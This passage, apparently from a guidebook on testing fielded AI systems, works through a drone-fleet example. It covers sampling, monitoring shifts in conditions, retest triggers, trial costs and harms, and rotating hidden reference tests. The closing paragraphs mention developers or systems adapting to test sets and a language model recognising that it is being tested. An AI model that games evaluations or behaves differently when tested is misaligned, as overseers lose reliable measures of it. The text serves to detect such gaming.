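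The test may not expose every diverged drone in the sample. If it exposes only half of them, the company needs a sample of 119 from a large fleet. Suppose normal drones miss a cable on 1 percent of passes and diverged ones on 21 percent. If each drone makes 20 passes and the company investigates any that misses twice or more, it will catch about 94 percent of the diverged drones it tests. It will also investigate about one normal drone in each sample of 59.

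A random sample can still miss a small group. If only four of the 200 drones have a new type of camera, a sample of 59 has a 24 percent chance of including none of them. The company should use its configuration records to test some drones from every group, and weight the results by group size.

Between these checks, the company compares the conditions its drones meet with the ones it tested. In the first example, the drones failed on 12 percent of deliveries on rainy nights but only 1.94 percent of all deliveries. If fine days, fine nights, rainy days and rainy nights become equally common in autumn, the expected failure rate rises to about 3.8 percent. The company can calculate this in advance from the weather forecast and the order book, as long as the failure rate within each condition stays the same.

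It should also decide in advance which changes will trigger a new test. The limits in this table are only illustrations.

| Change | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Software or hardware | Any new version | Test it on a few drones before the rest receive it |
| Mix of conditions | Expected failure rate above 3 percent | Restrict deliveries and retest in the conditions that have become common |
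| Unfamiliar conditions | More than 1 percent of deliveries in an untested condition | Keep drones out of it until they have passed a test |
| One drone | Two or more misses in 20 passes | Ground it and test others with the same configuration |
| Whole fleet | More than 1,300 failures in a month | Investigate and, if an update is to blame, return to the previous version |

The last limit is based on a usual failure rate of 2 percent. The fleet makes 60,000 deliveries in a thirty-day month, so about 1,200 should fail, and a count above 1,300 would rarely happen by chance if failures were independent. The count varies more than that because the drones fly in the same weather, so the company should check the limit against past months. A single drone makes only 300 deliveries a month and will usually have between 2 and 11 failures even if nothing is wrong with it. The company can therefore use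 monthly records to detect a small change that affects the whole fleet, but only a large change in one drone.

Finally, the company expands the range of permitted missions in stages. It might begin with supervised flights in daytime rain at a closed site, then allow them over a few streets, and add rainy nights only after the daytime flights meet a limit set beforehand. Each stage should use several drones. After a major change, the company may have to withdraw some permissions and repeat the stages.

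### Cost, missing labels and harm

The September guidebook warns that testing in service takes staff, equipment and data analysis, can interrupt operations and creates security and privacy risks. For the delivery company, such a plan means 1,180 short flights (20 passes by each of 59 drones), compared with 180,000 deliveries over the same three months. A company with 10,000 drones would also need to test only 59, so the cost per drone in the fleet would be much lower.

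Sampling is much less useful for small fleets. If one of an air force's 20 aircraft has diverged, testers have to examine 19 to have a 95 percent chance of including it, so they might as well examine all 20. For a few expensive machines, it may make more sense to put recording equipment on every one and learn as much as possible from ordinary missions.

A harder problem is that operators often don't find out whether the system was right. The delivery company usually learns whether a parcel arrived, but an air force may never learn whether an object its software labelled a missile was one. Monitoring the inputs can show that conditions have changed, but not whether the system handles the new conditions well. Somebody therefore has to check a random sample of cases by hand, not only those that drew complaints or in which the system reported low confidence.

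Incomplete reporting can also distort a trend. If customers report only half of all failed deliveries, a 2 percent failure rate looks like 1 percent. A simpler complaint form could double the apparent rate even if the drones hadn't changed.

Trials in real surroundings may also hurt people. Suppose the company doesn't know that its drones fail on 12 percent of rainy nights and wants to show that the rate is below 1 percent. It would need 300 flights without a failure. If it flew all 300 regardless of failures, about 36 would fail. If it began with 20 closely supervised flights and stopped at the first failure, it would have only an 8 percent chance of completing them. Stopping early limits accidents but can't prevent the first one. Where a single failure could kill someone, the early flights belong in a simulator or at a site without bystanders.

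Careful analysis can also remove some hazards before a test. The September guidebook describes a team that studied the planned flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures.

### Keeping reference tests fresh and secret

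A fixed set of tests lets the company compare this year's drones with last year's, but it gradually stops resembling their missions. If the company replaces the whole set at once, it can't tell whether a lower score means worse drones or harder tests. It could instead replace a fifth of the tests every three months, so that most stay the same from one round to the next and the whole set changes in fifteen months. Running the outgoing and incoming tests on the same drones would show how the tests differ in difficulty. Tests of a few rare hazards should stay longer, because the company needs to know if its drones get worse at handling them.

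Developers may also learn what the tests contain. Even if they never see the cases, they can use repeated scores to see which versions did better, and keep choosing versions that happen to suit the set. Manual 5000.101 calls for the independent set to grow over time, which helps only if the new cases stay hidden too. Testers can check for this problem by comparing a system's scores on old cases with its scores on new ones of similar difficulty. A much better score on the old cases suggests that the developers or the system have adapted to the test.

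A system that learns in service can adapt to the reference tests by taking them, so the tester should run them on a copy of the system, as with the AI assistants' monthly probes. Drawing some of the cases from recent use keeps the test set up to date and makes it harder for a language model to recognise that it is being tested.
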